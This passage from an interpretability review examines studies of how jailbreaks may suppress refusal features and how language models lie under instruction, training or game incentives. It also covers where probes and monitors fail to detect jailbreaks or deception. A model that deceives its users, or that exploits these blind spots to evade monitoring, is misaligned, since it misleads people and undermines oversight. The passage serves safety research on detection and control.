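|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (base) | 47 of 50 | 81.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (base) | 50 of 50 | 73.3% |
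| Qwen3-1.7B | 50 of 50 | 79.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 39 of 50 | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 of 50 | 53.8% |

The middle column requires only one flip in as many as 100 trials. Three language-model judges agreed with one another on 93.6% to 96.5% of jailbreak labels, so a single flip could be a labelling error. Labelling errors can't explain the high shares in the last column. Random variation between runs can't explain them either, because the models always output the most likely next token.

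The flips could still come from general disruption. Swain and Dutta did not ablate random features for comparison. *REINS* (2026), a study of steering models towards refusal, does include such a negative control, in which randomly chosen features are zeroed. Prakash and colleagues found that ablating random active features almost never led to compliance, which suggests that disruption would explain few of the flips in chat models.

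A more serious difficulty is that it is unclear what counts as a refusal in the base models. Swain and Dutta print pairs of responses from before and after ablation, selected for the greatest difference. In the Qwen3-8B pairs, the model declines before ablation and starts on the harmful task afterward. In many of the Gemma-2-2B pairs, it does neither. Before ablation, Gemma-2-2B continued a prompt about sharing pirated software with a news story about a company accused of spying on users. After ablation, the story was about a company accused of selling fake software. The label changed from refusal to compliance, although the first story contains no decision to refuse. The judges also agreed less often on which Gemma-2-2B responses were refusals (85.6% to 91.1%).

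In an earlier ablation run on ten Gemma-2-2B features, the features with narrow roles flipped the most refusals, though this pattern is only meaningful if the feature labels are reliable. A feature for requests to disclose confidential information flipped the most, at 85%, while the broadest feature flipped 49%. Swain and Dutta explain the difference by proposing that several other features share a broad feature's role, while a narrow feature has no substitute. But the estimates were not stable. L24/F4006, which responds to short commands to do something harmful, flipped 82% of refusals in the earlier run and 65% in the later one.

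In the chat models, the candidate features are close to the output. In Qwen3-8B, all of them are in layers 29 to 35, and 52% are in layer 35, the last. A feature in the last layer can affect only the choice of the next token, so some of these features may promote the opening words of a refusal without representing harm.

Another finding fits neither description well. Swain and Dutta compared the output directions of ten Qwen3-8B features with the model's refusal direction. Features with higher scores wrote more strongly away from refusal (a rank correlation of −0.82) and tended to write towards the direction of successful jailbreaks. They conclude that the refusal direction is a poor guide to which features matter. But six of the ten features are in the last layer, so no later layer could turn their output into a refusal. The study doesn't explain why the model refuses less without them.

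Ablating a feature simulates suppressing it completely. The experiment shows that some refusals depend on a feature being active, but it used only prompts on which, before ablation, the feature was active and the model refused. It therefore didn't test whether anything suppresses the feature in a jailbreak.

### Refused requests and their jailbreak versions

Swain and Dutta compared the same request before and after a jailbreak. They used an automated attack in which one language model keeps rewording a refused request, for example as fiction or technical documentation, until the target model complies. For each feature, they measured the change in average activation and the ratio of suppression strength on the jailbreak to suppression strength on the refused prompt. If jailbreaks suppress a feature, its activation should fall as suppression rises. If activation falls without a rise in suppression,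 the rewording has probably weakened the input that drives the feature.

The table gives some of the largest effects and two exceptions.

| Feature | CAP | Change in activation | Suppression, relative to refused prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, L27/F37712 | 4.238 | −80% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, L35/F133412 | 0.850 | −60% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, L31/F97078 | 0.726 | −55% | 3.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT, L28/F763 | 0.353 | −33% | 2.3 |
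| Gemma-3-4B-IT, L33/F305 | −1.583 | +16% | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2-2B, L22/F11742 | not given | 0% | 4.7 |

The results cover ten features from each of the three chat models. Activation fell for 20 of the 30 features, and suppression rose for 19 of those 20. Suppression fell for eight of the ten features whose activation rose. The two quantities therefore moved in opposite directions in 27 of 30 cases, as the hypothesis predicts. Ablating L33/F305 flipped more refusals (82.5%) than ablating any other feature, but the jailbreaks did not weaken it, so a feature can be important to refusal without being vulnerable to jailbreaks.

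#### What else could lower the activation

The ratio leaves out the positive inputs, so it can't show how much of a drop suppression caused. The activation of L31/F97078 fell by 24.2, from 44.1 to 19.9, while its suppression rose to 3.3 times its earlier value. A rise in suppression from 10 to 33 would account for nearly all of the drop, but a rise from 2 to 6.6 would account for less than a fifth, with the rest coming from weaker positive inputs. Hamblin and colleagues avoided this problem in their image network by adding up the excitatory and inhibitory inputs separately. Swain and Dutta could have done the same with the connections they had already computed.

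Prompt length may also distort the comparison, because they average a feature's activation over every token of the prompt. Suppose a feature averages 50 over a 20-token request. If a rewording adds 30 tokens of story on which the feature is inactive, the average falls to 20, a drop of 60%, even if the feature responds to the original words exactly as before. Features that respond to the story could also raise the average suppression, even though they are active on different tokens from those where the safety feature receives its drive. Comparing activations only on the words that express the request would remove this effect.

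Measured suppression can be only loosely related to activation, as results from the base model, Gemma-2-2B, show. Across 182 pairs of prompts, suppression rose 3.2- to 6.6-fold for all ten features tested, but only three lost activation. Three others became much more active, one by a factor of 18. Swain and Dutta suggest that longer, more elaborate prompts activate features that track document structure. They also suggest that the remaining four features become active only while the model writes, so a measurement on the prompt would miss them. That can't explain L22/F11742, which had an average activation of 90.5 on both versions of the prompt even though its suppression rose 4.7-fold. Either its positive inputs rose too, or the measured suppression did not reach it.

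The claim that a high score identifies the features a jailbreak suppresses also rests on an incomplete comparison. For Gemma-3-4B-IT, the comparison omits the four highest-scoring features, including L33/F225, whose score of 9.796 is more than twice that of any other feature in the study. Three of the omitted features are in the model's last layer. Swain and Dutta did include four other last-layer features, and three of those became more active under attack. They write that L33/F225 is among the features that lose the most activation, but they give no figure for it. For Qwen3-1.7B, the comparison omits the features ranked second to fourth.

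Even taken at face value, these results show partial suppression. L27/F37712 lost 80% of its activation but still averaged 11.9. A monitor reading that feature might still detect the jailbreak if the feature is less active on harmless prompts, but Swain and Dutta do not compare its activation on jailbreak and harmless prompts.

### Amplifying the suppressors

The third experiment kept the prompt fixed, which removes the concerns about wording and length. On refused prompts where a safety feature was active, Swain and Dutta multiplied the activations of all of that feature's active suppressors, from the last token of the prompt onwards. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen active features from the same layers.

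| Intervention | Average change in the safety feature | Refusals flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Suppressors × 2 | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressors × 4 | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressors × 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random features × 8 | −6% | 5% |

The effect grows with the strength of the intervention and is far larger than in the control. This also shows that the transcoder's negative connections correspond to real influences in the model, at least for these features. In the jailbreak comparison, suppression rose by a factor of two to four for the highest-scoring features, and amplification in that range turned 9% to 18% of refusals into compliance. Suppression of this size can therefore produce compliance on its own, but it does so in a minority of cases.

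If suppression and drive simply added, multiplying suppression by $k$ would add $(k-1)\gamma$, so the loss at × 4 would be three times the loss at × 2, unless the feature had already reached zero. The average loss grew only from 24% to 35%. Some features may have reached zero early while others hardly changed. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each block reads it, so enlarging some of its components shrinks the effect of the rest, including the drive. Swain and Dutta report only averages, which can't distinguish these possibilities.

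A larger uncertainty is whether the flips happened because the safety feature weakened. Its suppressors write to the residual stream, so their output can affect every later layer. They may weaken other safety features or promote compliance directly, and random features from the same layers would be less likely to do either. A further control could test this by amplifying the suppressors while holding the safety feature at its original activation. If the refusals still flipped, the suppressors would be causing the flips in some other way.

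Swain and Dutta also did not strengthen the safety features to see whether their suppressors weakened. Their results are therefore evidence that some features suppress safety features, but provide little evidence about whether the suppression is mutual. They do not describe what the suppressors represent. They propose that framing a request as fiction activates "story" features that suppress refusal, but their example is hypothetical.

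### Reversing the suppression

If a jailbreak works by suppressing a safety feature, then weakening the suppressors should bring back the feature, and perhaps the refusal too. Swain and Dutta tried this on prompts where a jailbreak had succeeded. The feature's activation rose, but they don't report by how much. A rise is expected if the feature was being suppressed, but it is partly a result of arithmetic, since removing a negative input from a sum usually raises the sum. The size of the recovery would show how much of the original drop was due to suppression.

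In a second version of the test, Swain and Dutta set a single feature back to the activation it had on the original refused prompt. This restored refusal in only 27 of the 182 jailbreaks of Gemma-2-2B, or 14.8%. The features whose ablation had the largest effects were not the best at restoring refusal. L24/F4006, whose ablation had flipped 82% of refusals in the early run, restored none. The broadest feature, which had the smallest effect in that run, restored 30%.

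Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal depends on several features together, so losing any one can break it, and restoring one is not enough while the others are missing. This is plausible. If it is correct, restoring the whole group should bring refusal back much more often than restoring one feature does, but they did not test this.

The same result could occur if a jailbreak strengthens the features that promote compliance enough to outweigh a safety feature, even after that feature returns to its original level. Agarwal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Overpower Refusal Rather Than Suppress It*, argues for this kind of explanation in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. A monitor could still read a safety feature that was outweighed rather than suppressed. Restoring all the suppressed features together would help distinguish this explanation from suppression. If the model still complied, suppression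 of those features could not be the main reason the jailbreak worked.

### The probe comparison

Swain and Dutta also tested whether the terms of their score help linear probes on Gemma-2-2B separate benign prompts from harmful ones that the model refused. One probe used the alignment, suppression and safety criticality of each of the 50 candidates, for a total of 150 inputs. Others used ordinary feature activations, and a last baseline used the projection onto a single refusal direction, following Arditi and colleagues.

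| Input to the classifier | AUROC, Gemma-2-2B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Score terms of the 50 candidates | 0.788 | 0.719 |
| Activations of all active features | 0.668 | 0.421 |
| Activations of the 50 candidates | 0.657 | not given |
| Refusal direction | 0.546 | 0.453 |

The score terms also reached 0.940 on Qwen3-1.7B and 0.771 on Llama-3.2-1B. Safety criticality contributed nothing to these results because it has the same value on every prompt. Of the other two terms, the Gemma-2-2B probe weighted alignment more heavily (0.255 on average) than suppression (0.147).

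Measuring suppression may not reveal information that activations lack. The connection weights are fixed, so $\gamma$ is a weighted sum of the activations of active features, and a linear probe that reads all those activations could in principle compute the same sum. Encoder alignment is a weighted sum of the residual stream, so it carries information about features below their thresholds, which sparse activations discard. A linear probe on the residual stream, or on the 50 alignments alone, would have access to the same information. Swain and Dutta tested neither probe, so the suppression terms may have added little. Their probe also adds its inputs together and, unlike some relational probes, never multiplies a feature's alignment by its suppression on the same prompt.

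#### Weak baselines

The baselines are surprisingly weak. The probe on Qwen3-8B's activations scored 0.421, although a probe trained and tested on the same kind of data should do no worse than guessing. Reversing its predictions would have given 0.579.

Simple linear methods have done much better elsewhere. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, took the difference between the average activations on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. Across 12 small models, including base models, this direction separated new harmful prompts from benign ones with a mean AUROC of 0.975. Most of those prompts were plainly worded, which makes the task easier than WildJailbreak. Llorente-Saguer also collected activations differently, taking the largest value of each activation over the prompt's tokens. The resulting directions were about 73°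 away from those found at the last token, where researchers usually measure refusal.

WildJailbreak is hard, but perhaps not hard enough to explain the gap. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a harm detector on the attention patterns of Llama-3.1-8B using a different dataset, and it still scored 0.850 on WildJailbreak. Detectors for four other models scored between 0.60 and 0.85. Harmless prompts with alarming wording are one reason the dataset is hard. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

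The labels may account for some of the rest. Gemini assigned them after reading each model's response. Both models received the same prompts, but Gemini labelled 43,095 of them benign for Gemma-2-2B and only 34,340 for Qwen3-8B, so at least 8,755 prompts got different labels for the two models. A probe that correctly recognised harmful requests would lose accuracy wherever the label reflected the response rather than the request.

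#### The missing jailbreaks

The comparison leaves out successful jailbreaks, which is its most important gap for monitoring. A probe that separates benign prompts from refused ones works on requests that the model already handles safely. Luo and colleagues show that this kind of success can be misleading. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 harmful requests inside jailbreak framings, and 27 succeeded. Their detector distinguished the harmful requests from benign ones in the same framings with an AUROC of 0.803. Its AUROC for distinguishing successful attacks from failed ones was only 0.220, because it usually scored the successful attacks as less harmful. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts, it blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones.

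Those results are consistent with the idea that successful jailbreaks lower the readings of safety-related features, but they do not identify suppression as the cause. Luo and colleagues also showed that the information was not lost. They trained a second classifier on the same attention measurements, labelled by whether each attack succeeded, and it ranked successful attacks above failed ones with an AUROC of 0.930. On natural WildJailbreak prompts, the AUROC fell to 0.725. To show that suppression terms help a monitor, Swain and Dutta would have to run their probe on successful jailbreaks and compare it with an ordinary probe trained on the same outcomes.

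### Replication and scope

The only replication so far appears to be Swain and Dutta's own. They repeated the search and the ablations on HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, starting from the models' responses to the new prompts. In Gemma-3-4B-IT, 33 of the 39 features validated on HarmBench had also passed on WildJailbreak. The overlap was 15 of 21 in Qwen3-1.7B and 31 of 43 in Llama-3.2-1B. For three shared features in Gemma-3-4B-IT, the share of refusals flipped differed by no more than two percentage points between the datasets. These figures make it unlikely that the candidates merely reflect the topics in WildJailbreak. Swain and Dutta did not repeat the experiments with matched prompts and amplified suppressors, which bear most directly on suppression.

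Swain and Dutta acknowledge that they used only one kind of attack for the matched prompts and no model above 8 billion parameters, so other jailbreaks and larger models may behave differently. They also note that their labels come from language models, that transcoders reconstruct a model's computation imperfectly, and that some suppressed features may be missing from the dictionary.

They also computed the connections from fixed weights and confirmed them by intervention only for the features they tested. These connections leave out attention, so if a jailbreak drew attention away from the harmful request, their measurements would show a fall in encoder alignment and no rise in suppression.

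## Honest and deceptive framing

The evidence that honesty and deception features suppress each other is much weaker than the evidence for suppression in refusal, because none of the main studies weakened one side and checked whether the other recovered. Mutual suppression seems plausible because a model that lies has to keep the true answer out of its response. Instructions to deceive change which features are active, and information about the truth usually remains in the activations. The case for suppression is also harder to state because researchers use terms like "truth probe" and "deception feature" for measurements of different things.

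### Truth, answer and intent

When a model has to judge a statement "True" or "False", three things can vary: what it represents as true (truth), what it is about to say (answer), and whether it is set to deceive (intent). Intent here means only a state that leads the model to give false answers, whether that state came from an instruction or from training.

| Statement | Instruction | Truth | Answer | Intent |
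|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan | Be honest | True | "True" | Honest |
| Tokyo is in Japan | Lie | True | "False" | Deceptive |
| Tokyo is in France | Be honest | False | "False" | Honest |
| Tokyo is in France | Lie | False | "True" | Deceptive |

Any two of the last three columns determine the third. Truth and answer are opposites when the model lies but always agree when it is honest, so a probe trained only on honest replies could be measuring either one.

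Suppression could affect how a model represents truth or intent. An instruction to lie might weaken the features that represent a statement as true, or features for deception might suppress features for honesty. Alternatively, the features for the true answer might stay fully active but influence the output less than those for the false answer, in which case no feature is hidden.

Existing detectors differ in whether they target truth or intent. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight linear probes from earlier work. One, which targets truth, was trained on simple factual statements labeled true or false. Another, which targets intent, was trained on the same statements placed after an instruction to be honest or dishonest. Even a probe for intent may work for only one kind of deception. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on instructed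 deception did worse on spontaneous deception than probes trained on spontaneous examples.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried to separate truth from the answer a user expects. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of true and false statements, such as empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds, and the probes transferred well between them. The probes did little better than guessing (an AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. They did equally poorly when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that the user expected false statements.

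One probe trained on all of these cases did well on every one, so a truth probe can fail even when the activations contain a direction that would have worked. However, steering along this probe's direction slightly reduced the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth increased it.

### Instructions to lie

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison of honest and deceptive instructions. They asked models to classify statements as true or false under three instructions. The truthful instruction described the model as an honest assistant and told it to assess the statement correctly, the deceptive one described it as dishonest and told it to assess the statement incorrectly, and the neutral one just asked for an assessment.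 Most of the datasets contained templated statements on topics such as cities, chemical elements and inventors, while two larger ones contained more varied factual claims.

The table shows the percentage of simple statements that some of the models classified correctly. Successful lying lowers it.

| Model and statements | Truthful | Neutral | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, affirmative | 97.1 | 97.3 | 10.3 |
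| Llama-3.1-8B, negated | 92.9 | 93.6 | 32.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, affirmative | 97.9 | 98.1 | 15.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, negated | 95.4 | 95.8 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-7B, affirmative | 96.1 | 96.0 | 92.2 |

Mistral-7B mostly did not lie when instructed to. Long and colleagues studied the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. These two models lied fairly reliably about affirmative statements but much less reliably about negated ones.

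For each layer and instruction, they trained a separate probe on the residual stream at the last token before the reply to predict the answer the instruction called for. The table gives the percentage accuracy of their better method, which separates a statement's truth from whether it is negated.

| Layer | Llama, truthful | Llama, neutral | Llama, deceptive | Gemma, truthful | Gemma, neutral | Gemma, deceptive |
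|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.9 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 49.8 | 48.4 |
| 16 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 79.2 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| 24 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 78.5 | 85.3 | 83.2 | 87.1 |
| 32 | 81.6 | 83.9 | 77.9 | 85.7 | 85.0 | 74.6 |

Accuracy starts near chance and rises over a few middle layers, at about the same depth under all three instructions. In Gemma it falls in later layers, but only under the deceptive instruction. Ordinary logistic regression was usually less accurate and varied more between tests.

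#### Features active under one instruction

Long and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to find what the deceptive instruction changes. They averaged each feature's activation over a dataset under each instruction and compared the averages. In Llama, the truthful and deceptive averages diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. The truthful and neutral averages stayed close throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 and more than 80% of active features in common. In Gemma, the divergence was greatest around layer 21.

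These averages mostly reflect intent. The datasets contain similar numbers of true and false statements, so averaging largely cancels anything specific to the truth of a statement or to the answer. The effect of the instruction remains, including the effect of its wording.

At each layer, Long and colleagues also identified the two features whose average activation changed most. On one of the varied collections, a layer-16 feature in Llama was active almost exclusively under the truthful instruction. At layer 32, a different feature was active under the deceptive instruction but not the truthful one. The researchers suggest that features in the middle layers suppress the truth and features in late layers amplify the deceptive answer.

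Suppression would produce this on-off pattern, but there are simpler explanations. A feature that responds to the word "honest" would be silent under the deceptive instruction because that word is missing. Choosing the features with the largest change also favours clean on-off patterns. The Llama dictionary keeps only the largest responses, so it can exclude a feature even without suppression. Long and colleagues did not intervene on any feature, so they could not distinguish these explanations.

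The neutral instruction would allow a partial check, because it contains neither "honest" nor "dishonest". If the layer-16 feature is also active under that instruction, it is probably on by default and something about the deceptive instruction turns it off. It would then resemble Claude's "can't answer" features, which known-entity features suppress. If the layer-16 feature is inactive under the neutral instruction, it may only be responding to the honest wording. Long and colleagues plotted individual features only for the truthful and deceptive instructions.

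### Whether the factual signal survives

Long and colleagues conclude that the model keeps its factual signal under deceptive instructions and that later layers change which answer gets the higher score. They conclude this because a single boundary in a middle layer predicts the instructed answer under all three instructions. In this report's terms, the true answer would be outvoted.

The probes do not establish this. Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction, so the boundary may differ between instructions. Even if a single boundary predicted the instructed answer every time, it would be tracking that answer rather than truth, because a boundary that tracked truth would mispredict the instructed answer whenever the instruction was to lie.

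The results do support a weaker conclusion. Under the deceptive instruction, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, and a probe's output satisfies

$$1 - \sigma(w \cdot x + b) = \sigma(-w \cdot x - b)$$

Reversing the labels therefore reverses the probe's weights and leaves its accuracy the same. A probe that predicts the instructed lie with 79% accuracy also predicts the truth with 79% accuracy once its output is reversed, so information about the truth is present. But a model that reliably gives the wrong answer has to carry that information in some form, possibly only as the answer it is about to give.

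*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to separate the truth from the model's answer. The prompt states a secret bit, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Training rewards the model for telling allies the truth and telling rivals the opposite. The model replies with a letter, and the code linking letters to values changes on every trial, so a probe cannot succeed just by predicting a particular letter.

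After this training, a Gemma-2-9B model lied to rivals every time. Jayabahu trained one truth probe on ally trials only and another on both kinds of trial, then tested both on new rival trials. At the last layer, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 (averaged over three training runs), while the other scored 1.000 on the same activations. On rival trials, the correct label for the answer is the opposite of the label for truth, so

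$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

The ally-trained probe predicted the answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might have concluded that the model had suppressed the truth.

In the models where this reversal occurred, ally-trained probes detected the truth perfectly at some earlier layers and reversed only at later ones. This fits Long and colleagues' proposal that the model represents the truth first and selects the false answer afterwards. But the prompt stated the bit, so the better probe may just have been detecting a copy of the input. It also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies.

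When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B, then rose to 1.000. Copying does not easily explain this delay. However, no model lied reliably in this version of the game.

Jayabahu also found a problem with Long and colleagues' method of training a separate probe for each instruction. Across 14 versions of a prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, separately trained probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Most of the apparent differences between prompts came from the probes rather than from a loss of information about the truth.

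A probe's ability to read the truth does not mean that the model uses it. Steering the reward-trained Gemma along the better probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested. A readable truth signal also does not rule out suppression of particular features, because the same information may be available elsewhere in the residual stream.

### A circuit for keeping secrets

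In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) used transcoders to study how Qwen3-4B keeps a secret. Each of their 100 prompts contained a random string, an instruction to keep it hidden or confidential, and a user's request for it. They counted a response as deceptive if it did not reveal the string. This definition includes open refusals, so the circuit they found may have more to do with declining a request than with lying.

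Lim and colleagues searched for relevant features by hand. They started from words such as "private" and "hidden", followed connections towards the output, and noted features related to secrecy, concealment or negation. They kept a feature if steering it changed whether the model revealed the secret. The resulting list has 112 entries, four of which are repeats. The ten most frequent features were each active on 55% to 95% of the prompts.

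These ten formed a network of positive connections. Two of them, labelled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", each fed into six features in the network, compared with an average of 1.6. So the features that promote concealment strengthen one another. Prakash and colleagues found the same for refusal features.

#### Steering the circuit

Lim and colleagues steered a feature by adding or subtracting five times its activation. Subtracting leaves the activation at −4 times its original value, which a transcoder feature never reaches in ordinary use.

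| Intervention on the top ten | Secret kept before steering | Secret revealed before steering |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken | 100% now reveal it | 0% now keep it |
| Strengthen | 50% now reveal it | 21% now keep it |

Strengthening the concealment features made the model reveal half of the secrets it had been keeping, the opposite of the expected effect. Large changes to these features in either direction may therefore disrupt secret-keeping, and this disruption could account for some of the 100%. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, steering along random directions also turned an average of 35% of deceptive responses honest.

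Lim and colleagues found that the top ten features had significantly larger effects than random groups from the rest of their list. This comparison favours the top ten, which were chosen for being active most often. The method multiplies a feature's existing activation, so it does nothing to an inactive feature. A narrower comparison used pairs from within the top ten. Weakening the two central features made the model reveal every secret, while weakening other pairs made it reveal 45.8% of them on average.

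#### Why suppression would not appear

The absence of negative connections is only weak evidence against suppression, because the search was likely to miss them, especially where suppression was strong. A feature that others completely suppress has zero activation, so it doesn't appear in a graph of active features. Lim and colleagues also kept a connection only if it appeared in at least 30% of prompts. If one feature completely suppressed another on 80% of prompts, their connection could appear in at most 20% and would be left out. The search could still detect partial suppression between two features that are both often active.

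The choice of features made this worse. The full list includes several labelled "reveal" or "disclosure", the obvious opposites of concealment. None is in the top ten, so the circuit does not show how they interact with the secrecy features. Lim and colleagues could have looked for suppression in their steering experiment by recording which inactive features became active when they weakened the top ten. If "reveal" features became active before the model began its reply, the secrecy features had probably been suppressing them.

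### Lying in Secret Agenda

If a dictionary contains features for deception, turning them down might make a model honest. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a game in which lying helps the player win. The model secretly leads a minority faction and wins if the other players elect it president. A prewritten transcript brings the game to its sixth round, where other players ask the model directly which side it is on. All 38 models tested lied at least once, although some played only a few games. The prompt told models to play ruthlessly to win, so the results do not show that models lie without encouragement.

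DeLeeuw and colleagues first looked at labelled features in a Gemma 2 dictionary. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Of the features they expected to see, only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

They then steered more than 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B, using a version of the game with snails and slugs in place of political parties. The model still claimed to be a snail when it was the slug leader, whether a feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to its minimum or its maximum. Steering could remove ordinary topics, such as bananas, from the model's responses.

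There were a few exceptions. Turning three features down together occasionally stopped the lie, but also made the text much less coherent. Turning up a feature for the language of formal declarations produced guilty confessions. A feature labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise would not.

#### Rival explanations

The automatic labels may be wrong. A label describes the text on which a feature is active, and a feature that is active on stories about liars need not be active when the model itself lies. This would explain why the features stayed inactive and why steering failed.

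This explanation may be incomplete, because features with similar labels have affected truthfulness in another study. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) steered features for deception and role-play in Llama 3.3 70B, including one with the same "tactical deception" label. On 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the model's truthfulness score was 0.44 with these features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. This comparison doesn't show whether turning them down made the model more truthful than usual or turning them up made it less truthful. The questions also test whether the model repeats misconceptions, which is quite different from lying to win a game.

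The dictionary may instead be incomplete. The model's lie could depend on activity that the dictionary does not reconstruct, on many features that each contribute a little, or on layers it does not cover. Goodfire's public dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, for example, covers only layer 50.

A third possibility is that other features suppress the deception features. This could explain why the deception features were silent and why turning them down had no effect, since they were already at zero. But the model lied anyway, so something else must have produced the lie, and suppression of deception features wouldn't explain it. A lying model would more plausibly suppress features that promote honesty, but DeLeeuw and colleagues focused their search on deception. Their results therefore favour wrong labels or an incomplete dictionary over suppression, but don't show which of those two is correct.

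Another analysis used 149 prompts about insider trading, this time ignoring the labels. Overall patterns of feature activity differed between responses that made the trade and responses that refused. But making an illegal trade is not the same as lying about it, and the features that differed most in one of the two dictionaries concerned subjects such as securities regulation and trade execution. The patterns may therefore reflect what the model was doing rather than whether it was being deceptive.

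### Sparse features and dense activations

If a dictionary is incomplete, probes on its features should perform worse than probes on the full ("dense") activations. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared the two at layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B. They trained probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. To set an upper limit on performance, they trained another probe on part of each test dataset, using activations recorded after asking the model whether its last response had been deceptive.

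The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression.

| Kind of lie | Dense | Sparse | Upper limit, dense | Upper limit, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

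Sparse features did about as well as dense activations, so the dictionary seems to have lost little of what these probes could use. If the same is true of the Secret Agenda models, wrong labels become a more likely explanation than an incomplete dictionary, because a probe can use informative features even if they are mislabeled. The comparison also weakly suggests that suppressed features carried little extra evidence of lying. Dense activations still contain the below-threshold inputs that a dictionary sets to zero, so dense probes might have done better if suppressed features had carried much more evidence.

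The probes transferred badly in both forms. The worst results came from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, where logistic regression had AUROCs of 0.13 and 0.14 at two depths when the model denied having hazardous knowledge. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents this kind of lie in the reverse of the way it represents a direct fabrication. As in Jayabahu's game, a reversed score can also mean that the probe learned something other than its label. Here it might have learned to recognise confident assertion, which would be more common in fabrications than in denials. The upper limit on AUROC for these denials was about 0.95, so missing information does not explain the low scores. Letting the probe use products of pairs of activations did not consistently improve the results.

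### A test for suppression

In studies of refusal, Swain and Dutta amplified suppressors and Prakash and colleagues ablated active features, and both measured how other features responded. The work on honesty includes no comparable experiment. Long and colleagues found features that switch off but did not look for the cause, and Lim and colleagues intervened on features but did not report which others switched on.

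Existing methods could fill this gap. Prompts like Jayabahu's, which differ only in the word "ally" or "rival", would remove most of the differences in wording that complicate Long and colleagues' comparison. The model would also have to work out the truth itself, so that a probe could not read a copy of the truth taken from the prompt. The experiment would need a model that lies reliably under those conditions, which Jayabahu did not obtain.

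Researchers would look for features that are active when the model is about to tell the truth and silent when it is about to lie. They would then ablate earlier-layer features that are active only before a lie, and measure the activity of the silent features before the model produces its first word. Ablating equally active but unrelated features would provide a control. Throughout, a fixed probe trained on both honest and deceptive trials would track the model's representation of the truth.

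If the silent honesty features became active while the truth probe's reading stayed the same, the deception features had been suppressing honest intent. If the probe's reading also rose, they had been suppressing the representation of the truth. If the answer changed but neither the honesty features nor the probe's reading did, other contributions to the output had probably outweighed the true answer. The reverse experiment, strengthening earlier honesty features and measuring later deception features, would test whether the suppression is mutual.

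A test for suppression between features must keep the model's weights fixed. In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) repeatedly removed deception features from DistilGPT-2, a small language model, and then trained it on false statements. Its measured capacity for deception dropped after each removal and returned within a few rounds of training. The training could have built new features for the task, so the recovery does not show that any existing features had been suppressed.

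## What monitors can read of a suppressed concept

When models in the honesty studies gave false answers, probes could often still recover the truth from their activations. The same question arises for any concept that a model keeps out of its response. Suppose a user asks for a description of a kitchen that doesn't mention knives, and the model complies. Three claims about the concept "knife" could then be true, and each needs its own test:

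| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A classifier can tell from the activations that knives are involved | Train a probe and try it on new prompts |
| Causally active | The model's representation of knives affects the description | Ablate it and see whether the description changes |
| Merely mentioned | The activations reflect the word "knives" in the prompt | Compare with a prompt that contains the word but doesn't forbid it |

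Mentioning a concept in the text is enough to make it decodable, because the activations at a word carry information about that word. Decoding a concept therefore doesn't show that the model uses it or that features suppress each other. A model could avoid saying "knife", for example, by keeping knife features below their activation thresholds, by cancelling what those features add to the residual stream, or by promoting other words more strongly at the output.

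### The white bear study

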